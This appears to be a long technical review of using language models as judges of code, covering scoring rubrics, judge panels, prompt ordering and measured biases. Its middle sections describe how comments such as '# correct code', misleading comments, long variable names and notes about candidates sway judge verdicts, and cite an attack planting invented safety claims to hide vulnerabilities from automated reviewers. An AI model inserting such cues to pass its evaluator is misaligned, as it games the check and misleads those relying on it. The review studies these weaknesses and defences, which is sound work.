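Suppose a judge finds both faults in the original median function. Reordering the caller's list is a logic error and crashing on an empty list is an unhandled edge case, so the score is 0.45. Sorting a copy fixes the first fault and raises the score to 0.95, and handling the empty list raises it to 1. In a search guided by this score, fixing the more serious fault would count for more, which it did not under the equally weighted rubric for the same function.

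However, the scale does not separate programs with several serious faults. A program with two logic errors scores 0, and so does one with three, so a search gets no reward for fixing the third. The penalties are also based on little data, since Tong and Zhang chose the ones that gave the best correlation on 32 tasks.

On the CoNaLa programs, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and no correct solution in the prompt, this method had a tau of 0.54, compared with 0.46 for ICE-Score and 0.47 for a one-sentence request for a score from 0 to 4. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.58 respectively, so the method's advantage again shrank with the better judge.

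### A panel of strategies

Asking one question many times doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time. Asking different questions can remove part of it, if the errors differ from one question to the next. Suppose the error from each prompt has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors from any two prompts have a correlation of ρ. The average of k prompts then has an error with a standard deviation of

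σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k).

If the correlation ρ between the prompts' errors is 0.5, averaging five prompts cuts the typical error by 23%, and adding more prompts can never cut it by more than 29%.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, built a panel of this kind from a single model, GPT-4o mini. They first called it SWE-Judge and later renamed it *SE-Jury*. The figures below come from the first version. The panel has five strategies:

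| Strategy | What the model does | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Scores the program | Optional |
| Rethink | Checks the reasons for its direct score and adjusts the score | Optional |
| Equivalence | Judges whether the program behaves like a correct solution | Required |
| Tests | Writes tests, then predicts whether the program would pass | Required |
| Key properties | Lists what makes a correct solution work and looks for it in the program | Required |

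The panel doesn't run the tests it writes, so it can still mispredict what the code does.

For each dataset, Zhou, Kim and colleagues take ten examples with human ratings and try every combination of two or more strategies. Direct scoring counts as two strategies, with and without a correct solution, which makes six strategies and 57 combinations. They keep the combination whose average score correlates best with the ratings. The table shows Kendall's tau between each method's scores and the human ratings.

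| Method | Python snippets | Code for game cards | Bug-fix patches | Code summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request for a score | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| ICE-Score | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| All strategies averaged | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Selected strategies | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The panel helped most with patches, where selecting the strategies accounted for nearly half of the gain over ICE-Score. For Python snippets, its Pearson correlation was much higher than ICE-Score's (0.71 against 0.30), but it ranked programs hardly better, and a search that only compares candidates needs the ranking. The paper reports gains of 5.9% to 183.8% over earlier methods. The largest gain is over a text-overlap formula on code summaries, so it is weak evidence of how much a panel improves on a single prompt.

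The panel agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other on snippets (a kappa of 0.24 against 0.26) and patches (0.67 against 0.60), but much less well on summaries (0.05 against 0.16).

The panel is of limited use in a search because three of its strategies need a correct solution, which isn't available when searching for a new program. The winning combination was also chosen from 57 using only ten examples. A correlation of 0.6 estimated from ten examples has a standard error of about 0.2, so that combination may have won partly by chance.

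It may be possible to weight judges without human ratings. *Who can we trust?* (2026) jointly estimates each judge's reliability and ranks the candidates, using only the judges' pairwise comparisons. This consistently beat simple averaging, but the experiments were on ordinary text, not code.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested whether a judge becomes more accurate when it has to justify its verdict. The study paired a correct function with a buggy one for each of over 700 tasks from three collections of short Python exercises (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). The judge saw the task description and one of the two functions, but no tests.

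They used three prompts. The simplest asks only whether the code meets the requirement, yes or no. Another asks for the same verdict followed by a short explanation. The longest asks for the verdict and then, if it is no, an explanation and corrected code. The table gives the false rejection rate followed by the false acceptance rate on HumanEval.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
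|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

All five judges were stricter with the longest prompt than with the simplest. Adding only a request for an explanation had a less consistent effect and made Mistral more lenient. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 with the simplest prompt to 451 with the longest, while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none.

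The false acceptance rates are far below those of judges that assess patches to real software, probably because these functions are short and self-contained. GPT-4o accepted none of the 164 buggy functions, but with a sample that small, its true false acceptance rate could still be almost 2%.

The harm from the extra strictness depends on the search. If half of the candidates are correct and a loop stops at the first one GPT-4o accepts, it needs 2.6 candidates on average with the simplest prompt and 7.5 with the longest. The longer search may be worthwhile when wrong programs are dangerous and candidates are inexpensive to generate. Strictness does more harm in a revision loop, where a false rejection sends a correct program back to the generator with a description of a fault that doesn't exist.

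### Why the judges rejected correct code

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main complaint. Four complaints accounted for 87% of the explanations. The examples in the table are invented, and each is a mistaken criticism of the median function that sorts a copy.

| Complaint | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is wrong | 48.2% | "It does not find the middle value correctly." |
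| The code lacks something the task never asked for | 14.1% | "It must reject values that are not numbers." |
| A boundary is wrong | 13.2% | "The index `n // 2` is one too high." |
| The judge misread the task | 11.7% | "It should return the sorted list." |

Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare. Claims that the logic was wrong often came without an input on which the code would fail, so neither a person nor a program could easily check them.

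Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o, acting as a checker, found 61 contradictions in its own replies, and in 93% of them the verdict was no but the explanation defended the code. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them a yes verdict was followed by a description of defects. A loop that uses the verdict to select programs and the explanation to revise them would receive conflicting signals in these cases.

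A judge can also correctly reject code but misdiagnose the bug, which matters when a generator needs to know the cause to repair the code. When GPT-4o was given the longest prompt and correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval function, its explanation matched the recorded symptom 98% of the time but the type of bug only 59% of the time. The symptoms were easy to match because they were broad, such as "incorrect output".

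### Were some of the rejections fair?

A task description can allow more than one correct behaviour. For example, if the reference function returns 0 for an empty list and the description doesn't mention empty lists, a judge could reasonably object, but the objection would be an error under Jin and Chen's labels. Jin and Chen acknowledge this problem but don't estimate how common it is.

The amount of detail in the task description seems to affect the judge's accuracy. With the simplest prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 58.5% of the correct functions in MBPP, where descriptions are often a single sentence, but only 26.2% of those in HumanEval, where they usually include worked examples. Newer judges can be right when they disagree with the labels, as the Claude 5.5 reviewers described earlier often were.

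But incomplete descriptions probably don't explain most of the increase. Given the same descriptions, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the HumanEval functions with the simplest prompt and 120 with the longest. A longer prompt could help a judge notice a real ambiguity it had missed, but the most common complaint was a vague claim that the logic was wrong. Someone would have to read a sample of the rejections to determine how many were fair.

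### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen's remedy treats the judge's fix as a prediction that a computer can check. If the judge rejects a function and supplies a corrected version, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. The results decide whether the rejection stands:

| Original | Fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
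| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the judge again, up to twice; if still unresolved, keep the rejection |

The five judges' average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its false acceptance rate rose from zero to 1.8%. The starting rates differ a little from those in the main experiment, and by ten points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (46.0% instead of 36.0%), so changes of a few points between prompts may be noise.

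The experiment makes the filter look better than it would be in many searches, because the filter uses the same benchmark tests that define a correct function. Someone who has those tests can run them and may not need the judge's verdict on correctness. Without them, the filter would depend on GPT-4o's tests, and Jin and Chen do not report how well those work alone.

Suppose a judge correctly rejects the original median function because `values.sort()` reorders the caller's list, and proposes sorting a copy. If the tests check only returned values, both versions pass with the same outputs, and the filter overturns the rejection. A test that also compares the list before and after the call would prevent this. The judge's complaint identifies the missing test, so a loop could add a test for that fault before running the two versions.

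### Reasons before the score

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026), Wahi tested six rounds of changes to a judge's prompt by comparing its ratings of 54 directories of source code with reference ratings. The judge rated code quality from 1 to 5 and belonged to an unnamed family of commercial models released in 2026.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
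|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for event subscriptions left open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions produced no improvement in exact matches. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric alone and only changed the order of the reply, in effect from the first of these formats to the second:

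```
{"score": 4, "reasons": "..."}
{"reasons": "...", "score": 4}
```

A language model writes from left to right, so only what comes before the score can influence it. Let c be everything in the prompt, s the score and r the reasons. If the score comes first, the model draws s from P(s | c) and then r from P(r | c, s), so the reasons can justify the score but not change it. If the reasons come first, the model draws r from P(r | c) and then s from P(s | c, r), so a fault described in the reasons can lower the score. This may also be why the step-by-step checks in round 4 had so little effect, since the reply format still put the score before the reasons.

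The evidence for the gain is weak. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% means that ratings matched on 28 directories instead of 23, and the original prompt had already matched 25. Even if the new order corrected five ratings and made no correct ones wrong, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Each prompt was also run only once. The drop in average error is somewhat more encouraging, because it also reflects ratings that moved closer without matching exactly.

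The reference ratings are a further weakness, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model that Wahi had calibrated against those 15 rated the other 39, so most of the measured agreement is between two models. The final prompt had matched 12 of the engineers' 15 ratings (80%), but Wahi had used those 15 directories for tuning. If those 12 matches are among the 28 matches overall, the prompt matched only 16 of the other 39 ratings (41%).

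### Why the two results can both be true

Jin and Chen found that asking for reasons made most judges reject correct code more often, while Wahi found better agreement when the reasons came before the verdict. These results are compatible because Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the explanation after the verdict. The explanation therefore came too late to affect the verdict, but the request for it could have, because the model reads the whole prompt before it answers. A prompt that discusses what is wrong and how to fix it may make the model more likely to judge the program faulty. Jin and Chen similarly suggest that longer prompts may imply stricter criteria.

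The judges also started with opposite faults. Wahi's gave high ratings to code with serious defects, so becoming stricter would bring it closer to the reference ratings. Jin and Chen's judges already rejected a quarter or more of the correct functions with the simplest prompt, so becoming stricter made this worse. Part of Wahi's gain could therefore come from lower scores overall rather than better reasoning, but Wahi doesn't report whether the scores fell.

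Wahi's last round directly compared analysis before and after the judge's rating, but only for code quality. Neither study made this comparison for yes-or-no verdicts on correctness, though Tong and Zhang came closest. They found that the judge was more accurate when it gave an analysis before its verdict than when it answered only yes or no, but they did not test the same analysis after the verdict.

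The study found that putting the reasons first is not enough. Telling GPT-3.5 to think step by step gave an accuracy of 69% on the introductory exercises, compared with 74% for the study's two-call method. In one example, the task was to find the largest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value. The code was correct, but the judge's response began with the verdict that it did not meet the requirements, then wrongly gave as the reason that the code ignored how often each number occurs. In another example, the function contained no working code, but the judge wrote a complete version itself and then concluded that "this code snippet" met the requirements.

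A prompt can discourage an early verdict by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on one. For the median function, it could have the judge trace a call on the list 3, 1, 2 and write down the returned value and the final state of the list before commenting on correctness. Jin and Chen suggest that a judge rejecting code should have to quote the requirement the code violates and give an input that shows the failure. They did not test this rule, but a computer could run the input and discard the complaint if the code handles it correctly.

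## What changes the verdict when the program's behaviour stays the same?

A judge's verdict can depend on parts of a program that have no effect when it runs. For example, adding the comment `# correct code` made six models from 2024 and early 2025 more likely to accept a program, whether or not it was correct. A search keeps any change that raises the score, so it would keep such a comment.

Notes in the prompt, such as a claim that one program is a refined version of the other, can also change the judge's verdict. To test the effect of code features or prompt notes, researchers change one detail without changing the program's behaviour, then run the judge again. A judge that assesses only correctness should give the same verdict, because the change doesn't affect whether the program is correct.

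### Comments, names and unused functions

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). For each problem, they picked one correct and one incorrect program that people had submitted, and removed the comments. They then made six altered versions of each program. Four add comments, one replaces every variable name with 24 random letters, and one adds a function that the program never calls.

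The judges reasoned through each program before answering "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives the share of correct Python programs that each judge accepted, then the share of incorrect ones it accepted.

| Change to the code | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 37% | 64% / 19% | 80% / 37% | 49% / 17% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92% / 49% | 83% / 35% | 88% / 48% | 83% / 42% |
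| Comment: an expert wrote this | 85% / 39% | 63% / 19% | 81% / 40% | 46% / 17% |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 80% / 29% | 53% / 13% | 76% / 32% | 50% / 15% |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 61% / 18% | 49% / 15% | 69% / 24% | 25% / 7% |
| Random variable names | 87% / 45% | 73% / 31% | 84% / 48% | 50% / 18% |
| One unused function | 78% / 33% | 61% / 20% | 82% / 43% | 44% / 17% |

The "correct code" comment raised acceptance for all six general-purpose judges in all five languages, by 5 to 35 points for correct programs and 7 to 31 points for incorrect ones. The comments about an expert changed acceptance by at most six points, although some contained the words "guarantees a correct solution". One possible reason for the difference is that the prompt asks for the word "correct" or "incorrect", so the shorter "correct code" comment supplies the answer.

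Comments that misdescribed the code had the largest downward effect, changing accuracy by 15 points on average. They reduced GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 87% to 60%. In one example, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning to justify a rejection. Comments saying that a beginner wrote the code lowered acceptance in 95% of cases, with an average change of about six points.

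Random names usually raised acceptance, even though they make code harder for people to read. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code, Moon and colleagues found that random one-letter names lowered acceptance, but names of two or more letters raised it, and the effect grew with length up to the maximum of 48 letters. They suggest that the judge may associate long names with sophistication.

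Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Wahi found that judges of code quality let conventional names, clean structure and descriptive comments outweigh serious defects. Names and comments are legitimate evidence of quality, but the judges gave them too much weight. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo rejected many functions after harmless changes, but it had accepted all of them beforehand, so its verdicts could change only from acceptance to rejection.

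Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect across judges, but adding more did affect Gemini 2.0 Flash in a further test. With eight unused functions, it accepted 89% of correct Python programs, up from 80%, and 53% of incorrect ones, up from 37%. Its acceptance became weaker evidence that a program is correct, multiplying the odds by 1.7 instead of 2.2. The programs also became about six times as long, so the test can't show whether the judge responded to apparent complexity or to length.

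Length may affect newer judges' verdicts less. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of answers to general questions. They found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. But they did not hold quality fixed, so they could have missed a preference for length if the longer answers were slightly worse.

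### A shift in strictness

In most rows of the table, the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs rise or fall together. Depending on the change, GPT-4o accepted 61% to 92% of the correct programs, but its acceptance rate for incorrect programs stayed 43 to 51 percentage points lower. The changes mostly made the judge stricter or more lenient, and had less effect on its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

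Shahriar and colleagues found a similar pattern in security reviews (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). They gave eight models functions with added details such as the author's name or an earlier verdict of "SAFE", and these details mainly changed how readily the models reported a vulnerability.

If every candidate in a search has the same comment, and the comment makes the judge more or less strict, the number of candidates it accepts changes but their ranking may hardly change. The comment does more harm when only some candidates have it. Llama 3.1 8B was more than twice as likely to accept an incorrect Python program marked "correct code" (28%) as a correct one without a comment (12%).

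### Do larger models resist better?

Moon and colleagues conclude that size doesn't make a judge more robust, and that larger models can be more vulnerable. Comments that misdescribe the code changed accuracy by 21 points for GPT-4o, 16 for GPT-4o-mini, 19 for Llama 3.1 70B and 12 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures are weak evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, because the smaller ones accepted few programs to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 12% of correct Python programs, so its rate could fall by at most 12 points. It fell to 2%, a loss of five-sixths. The larger model, GPT-4o, was less affected in relative terms, since its rate fell from 85% to 61%, a loss of less than a third.

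How much the "correct code" comment sways a model seems to depend more on the model's developer than on its size. The comment raised acceptance of correct Python programs by 34 percentage points for both Llama models, but by only 8 for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on code did not protect CodeLlama 34B, which accepted 79% of incorrect Python programs without a comment and 98% with it.

All these judges are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites a 100-sample benchmark in which Thornton found no significant effect of adversarial comments on frontier models, though a sample that small could miss an effect of a few points. It also cites Alexopoulos and colleagues, who found that blunt claims in the descriptions accompanying code changes sometimes backfired by raising suspicion, but that repeatedly refined descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities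 from automated reviewers. A judge unaffected by a crude comment may therefore still be vulnerable to a cue tuned against it by a person or a search.

### Asking the judge to write tests

Moon and colleagues also tested a possible remedy on Python code, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The judge writes at least three test cases from the task description, then works through the code with them before giving a verdict.

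The test cases helped most against comments that misdescribed the code. These comments lowered acceptance of correct programs by 11 points under the original prompt, but by only 3 with the test cases. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points, but its effect on incorrect programs fell from 12 points to 7. The test cases also reduced the judge's average accuracy on unaltered code from 72% to 67%, mainly because the judge rejected more correct programs.

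If a computer, rather than the judge, ran the tests, a comment in the code would not affect the result, because the judge writes the tests before it sees the code.

### Notes about the candidates

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues kept the code the same and changed the prompt around it. They used the pairs from all three CodeJudgeBench tasks. The judges were the general model Qwen3-4B, the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and the unspecified GPT model.

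One of the twelve cues tested is the order of the two answers. The other eleven are notes about the answers' supposed origin or style, including one that says the judge's own model family wrote the first answer. The descriptions in each note are tied to position, so they stay the same if the answers are swapped. For example, the note on tone describes the first answer's author as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative.

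The table shows how often the two Qwen models chose the right solution when it came first, and then when it came second.

| Description of the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 61% / 44% | 68% / 75% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 93% / 8% | 76% / 67% |
| Refined revision of a draft | 87% / 17% | 77% / 65% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% / 24% | 72% / 72% |
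| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 74% / 32% | 74% / 70% |
| 90% of developers prefer this style | 58% / 47% | 61% / 76% |
| Rich formatting and engaging trivia | 55% / 50% | 64% / 80% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30% / 72% | 58% / 80% |

The notes on tone and refinement made both judges more likely to choose the first answer. The descriptions "extended" and "rich formatting" made them less likely to choose it, so a description that sounds like praise can count against an answer.

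When a note said that one answer was a refined version of the other, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose that answer 83% of the time even when it was wrong, so it largely relied on the note instead of assessing the code. Using such a note can be reasonable, because a person who learned that one program was a corrected version of the other might also expect it to be better.

### Why the same note raises and lowers accuracy

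A note that favours the first answer adds correct verdicts when that answer is right and wrong verdicts when it isn't. A simple model separates this push from the judge's ability to read code. Let d measure how strongly the code itself leads the judge to the right answer, and c how strongly everything else pushes it towards the first answer. Both are in standard deviations of the judge's random error. If that error follows a normal distribution, then

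P(correct verdict | right answer first) = Φ(d + c)

P(correct verdict | right answer second) = Φ(d − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

When Qwen2.5-Coder-3B judges solutions, adding the note on tone lowers d from 0.07 to 0.03 and raises c from 0.21 to 1.41. The note therefore influences the verdict far more than the difference between a right and a wrong program does. Averaged over both orders, accuracy falls only from 53% to 51%, but the share of verdicts for the first answer rises from 58% to 92%.

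Qwen3-4B distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better, with a sensitivity (d) of about 0.57, and the notes affect its verdicts less. The note on refinement changes its response bias (c) from −0.12 to 0.17 but leaves d almost the same. A test that always put the right answer first would show a gain of nine points, which could lead a researcher to recommend the note.

A judge can switch to the correct verdict without finding a better reason. In one pair, Qwen3-4B first chose the wrong program on the grounds that the right one might miss the best solution. Given a note that the right program came with step-by-step reasoning, it chose that program instead, mainly for its speed, without resolving whether the program might miss the best solution.

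Zhao and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind individual verdicts. In one difficult pair, where the right program came first, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave that program a probability of 1%. Adding the sentence about a confident tone raised this to 71%.

### Doubts about the GPT results

Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that distracting text lowered GPT's accuracy on test cases from 77.5% to 62.5%. In their detailed results, however, accuracy with the distracting note, which is about formatting and trivia, is 61.0%, and 62.5% is the figure for a note that names a well-known model. They report GPT's accuracy only when the right answer comes first, so neither figure shows whether GPT became worse at judging or just less inclined to choose the first answer.

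There is probably also an error in the GPT results as a whole, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence that a stronger judge is affected. Each of the eleven notes changes GPT's overall accuracy on each of the three tasks by the same amount as it changes Qwen3-4B's, to a hundredth of a percentage point. The note about formatting, for instance, lowers both judges' accuracy on test cases by 16.50 points. Separate measurements of two models would almost never agree in all 33 cases.

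Qwen3-4B's accuracy figures also need correcting because they leave out its many missing verdicts. It gave a usable verdict for only 49% of solutions, 42% of repairs and 41% of test cases. If missing verdicts counted as errors, its accuracy on solutions without a note would fall from about 71% to about 35%.

### Consistent and wrong

In the repeated runs by Zhao and colleagues without a note, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict twice for 84% of solutions, 91% of repairs and 71% of test cases. The note on tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's consistency on solutions from 59% to 86%, because the model then nearly always chose the first answer, right or wrong.

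Newer models can also give consistent verdicts on repeated runs while favouring one answer position. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B had repeat reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but their rates of choosing the first answer were 12.5 and 19.2 points away from an even split. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of an even split, and GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away.

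### Five calls on one program

Averaging repeated calls reduces random error but not systematic error, which the judge repeats on every call. The invented scores below are for the median function that reorders the caller's list, with and without a comment saying "correct code". In this example, reviewers would give either version a 4.

| Version | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Call 5 | Mean |
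|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| With the comment | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |

Within each row, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the mean of five has a standard error of about 0.5. Averaging 500 calls would reduce this to about 0.05, but if the comment adds two points on average, the mean for the commented version would still be about two points too high.

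Majority voting can make a systematic error worse. If a judge wrongly accepts a program on 40% of calls, a majority of five calls accepts it 32% of the time, so voting helps. If a comment in the code raises that rate to 60%, the majority accepts it 68% of the time.

Repeated calls are still useful when the noise is large. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61% of comparisons from a set of general questions. Yagubyan found that it took 11 calls on average for the majority verdict to match the majority of 50 calls with 95% probability, and 15 for questions with especially variable verdicts. Repeating calls identifies the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

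Lowering the temperature doesn't remove systematic error. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested 11 essay judges at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and each judge's average severity changed by less than 1% of the scale.

Averaging several calls to the judge can reduce a systematic error if the calls vary the detail that causes it. For example, when Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Averaging over several wordings would cancel part of that effect, but repeating the same wording would not.

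### Swapping the order

Order swapping, as in Feedback Descent, guards against position bias by showing the judge each pair of programs in both orders and counting a win only if the judge picks the same program both times. This doubles the number of calls and discards the result for every pair on which the two verdicts differ.

A weak judge's verdict can change with the order of the answers on a large share of pairs. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right on 61% of solutions when the right answer came first and 44% when it came second. If its verdicts in the two orders were independent, they would agree on about 49% of pairs, and only 55% of the agreed verdicts would be right. Swapping the order would remove the preference for a position, but it wouldn't make the judge better at reading code.

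When swapping the order of the two programs changes the verdict, Zhao and colleagues recommend seeking other evidence about the pair, such as compilation, tests or a human review. A search that records only a tie loses the information that the verdict depended on the order.

Swapping the order of the two programs also doesn't remove the effect of a cue inside one of them. A comment saying "correct code" helps its program in either position, so the judge can pick the wrong program both times. Crupi and colleagues scored each program separately because this avoids order effects without a second comparison. But the judge then can't compare the two programs line by line, and it often gives programs of similar quality the same score.

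### Removing comments

Moon and colleagues added their comments to code that had none, so deleting all comments would undo four of their six changes. Telling the judge to distrust comments is a weaker defence. *Trusting the Tool* describes an attack called ALIBI, which uses comments with invented safety claims and invented tool reports. Separating the code from these comments worked better than warning the model about them.

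However, deleting comments also discards explanations that a judge may need. A comment such as "sort a copy because callers rely on the original order" explains why a line exists and gives the judge a claim to check. Without comments, the judge also can't assess whether the documentation is accurate, which matters if the goal includes maintainable code. One solution is to assess correctness without comments and readability with them, which takes a second call. In both calls, the judge can still be influenced by claims elsewhere in the program, such as a function named `verified_median` or a printed message.

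### Normalising style

An automatic formatter gives every candidate the same spacing and line breaks without changing any names. It removes little that is relevant to correctness, but a judge can no longer assess the author's layout.

Replacing all variable names with standard ones is a much bigger change. Renaming `temperatures_by_date` to `v1`, for example, removes a name that suggests the order of a list matters. The new names also affect the verdict themselves. Even names made of two random letters made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient than the original human-written names did. Renaming variables the same way in every candidate may make the comparison between them fairer, but a fixed pass mark would need to be reset, and the judge's error rates on ordinary code would no longer apply.

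Conventional software can also delete functions that nothing calls. This would remove the padding that Moon and colleagues added, but a function with no caller in one file may be used elsewhere in the project, and deleting it could make the program look incomplete.

### Leaving out labels

The notes that Zhao and colleagues tested are easier to avoid because whoever writes the judge's prompt can leave them out. But a search loop might still include something similar by accident. If it compares a revised program with the current one, it might label the two "revision" and "current version", which resembles the note on refinement. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B as the judge, such a loop could accept most revisions regardless of their quality.

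Neutral labels in random order avoid this. They also hide which program is the revision and what fault it was meant to fix, so the judge can't check whether the revision fixed it. The loop could check the fix in a separate call that doesn't choose a winner.

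## Can a model judge its own code fairly?

In many search loops, including the default setup of Anthropic's Outcomes, the same model writes a program and judges it. How well that works depends on four separate questions:

| Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Confidence: can the model tell when its answer is right? | Compare its stated probability of being right with test results |
| Self-correction: can it find and fix its own errors on rereading? | Compare its accuracy before and after a revision without outside feedback |
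| Self-preference: does it rate its own work above equally good work by others? | Compare its verdicts on its own work and on equally good work by others |
| Self-report: does it describe its results accurately? | Compare its write-up with an independent measurement |

How much a judge favours its own code is a separate question from how often it misses its own errors. A judge that passes 40% of all wrong programs, regardless of author, has no self-preference but often misses its own errors. A judge that passes 4% of its own wrong programs and 2% of everyone else's favours its own work, yet it still catches nearly all of its errors.

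### Confidence in an answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models answer questions, including short programming exercises, and then estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. The estimates were informative, especially from larger models, and they improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the same question.

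Such estimates are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right. But a calibrated model may still be unable to choose between its own programs. If it solves 60% of problems and gives every program a probability of 60%, its estimates are perfectly calibrated but useless for best-of-n selection. The confidence signals that Campos and colleagues tested had a milder form of this weakness.

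### Finding and fixing errors

A model can have low confidence in an answer without being able to locate the fault. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy usually didn't improve and sometimes fell. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

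A short calculation shows why that matters. Let c be the share of answers that are right before the revision, a the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

accuracy after revision = c(1 − h) + (1 − c)a.

If 80% of a model's answers are right, and it then fixes 20% of the wrong ones but breaks 5% of the right ones, its accuracy stays at 80%. Stopping whenever an answer is right keeps the model from breaking it and raises accuracy to 84%, but only someone who already has the correct answers can do that. TextGrad's gains on LeetCode problems don't contradict Huang and colleagues' findings, because its prompts included results from visible tests.

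A model that can solve a problem can still misjudge other models' solutions to it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CodeJudge-Eval* with 1,860 programs that 16 models had written for problems from programming websites. GPT-4o wrote correct code for 120 problems but correctly judged other models' solutions to only 31 of them. The figures were 107 and 36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 119 and 7 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

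In one example, the task was to find the number up to x with the largest digit sum, choosing the larger number in a tie. A model solved it, then accepted a program that lowers the first digit that isn't 9 and turns every later digit into 9. That program changes 48 to 39, even though both have a digit sum of 12 and 48 is larger.

Part of the gap between writing and judging code comes from the format, since in the hardest version of the benchmark the judge must choose among nine labels for different kinds of failure. But even with three labels, GPT-4o judged only 84% of the programs correctly, and always choosing the most common label would have scored 81%.

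These judges are old, and they judged other models' work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models from 2025 as judges of their own programs as well as other models'. The models wrote solutions to 177 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, then predicted whether each program would pass each of the benchmark's private tests. The table shows how often seven of these judges marked a failed test as passed.

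| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Other families' failed tests marked as passed | Accuracy on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 22% | 92% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 51% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6% | 8% | 65% |

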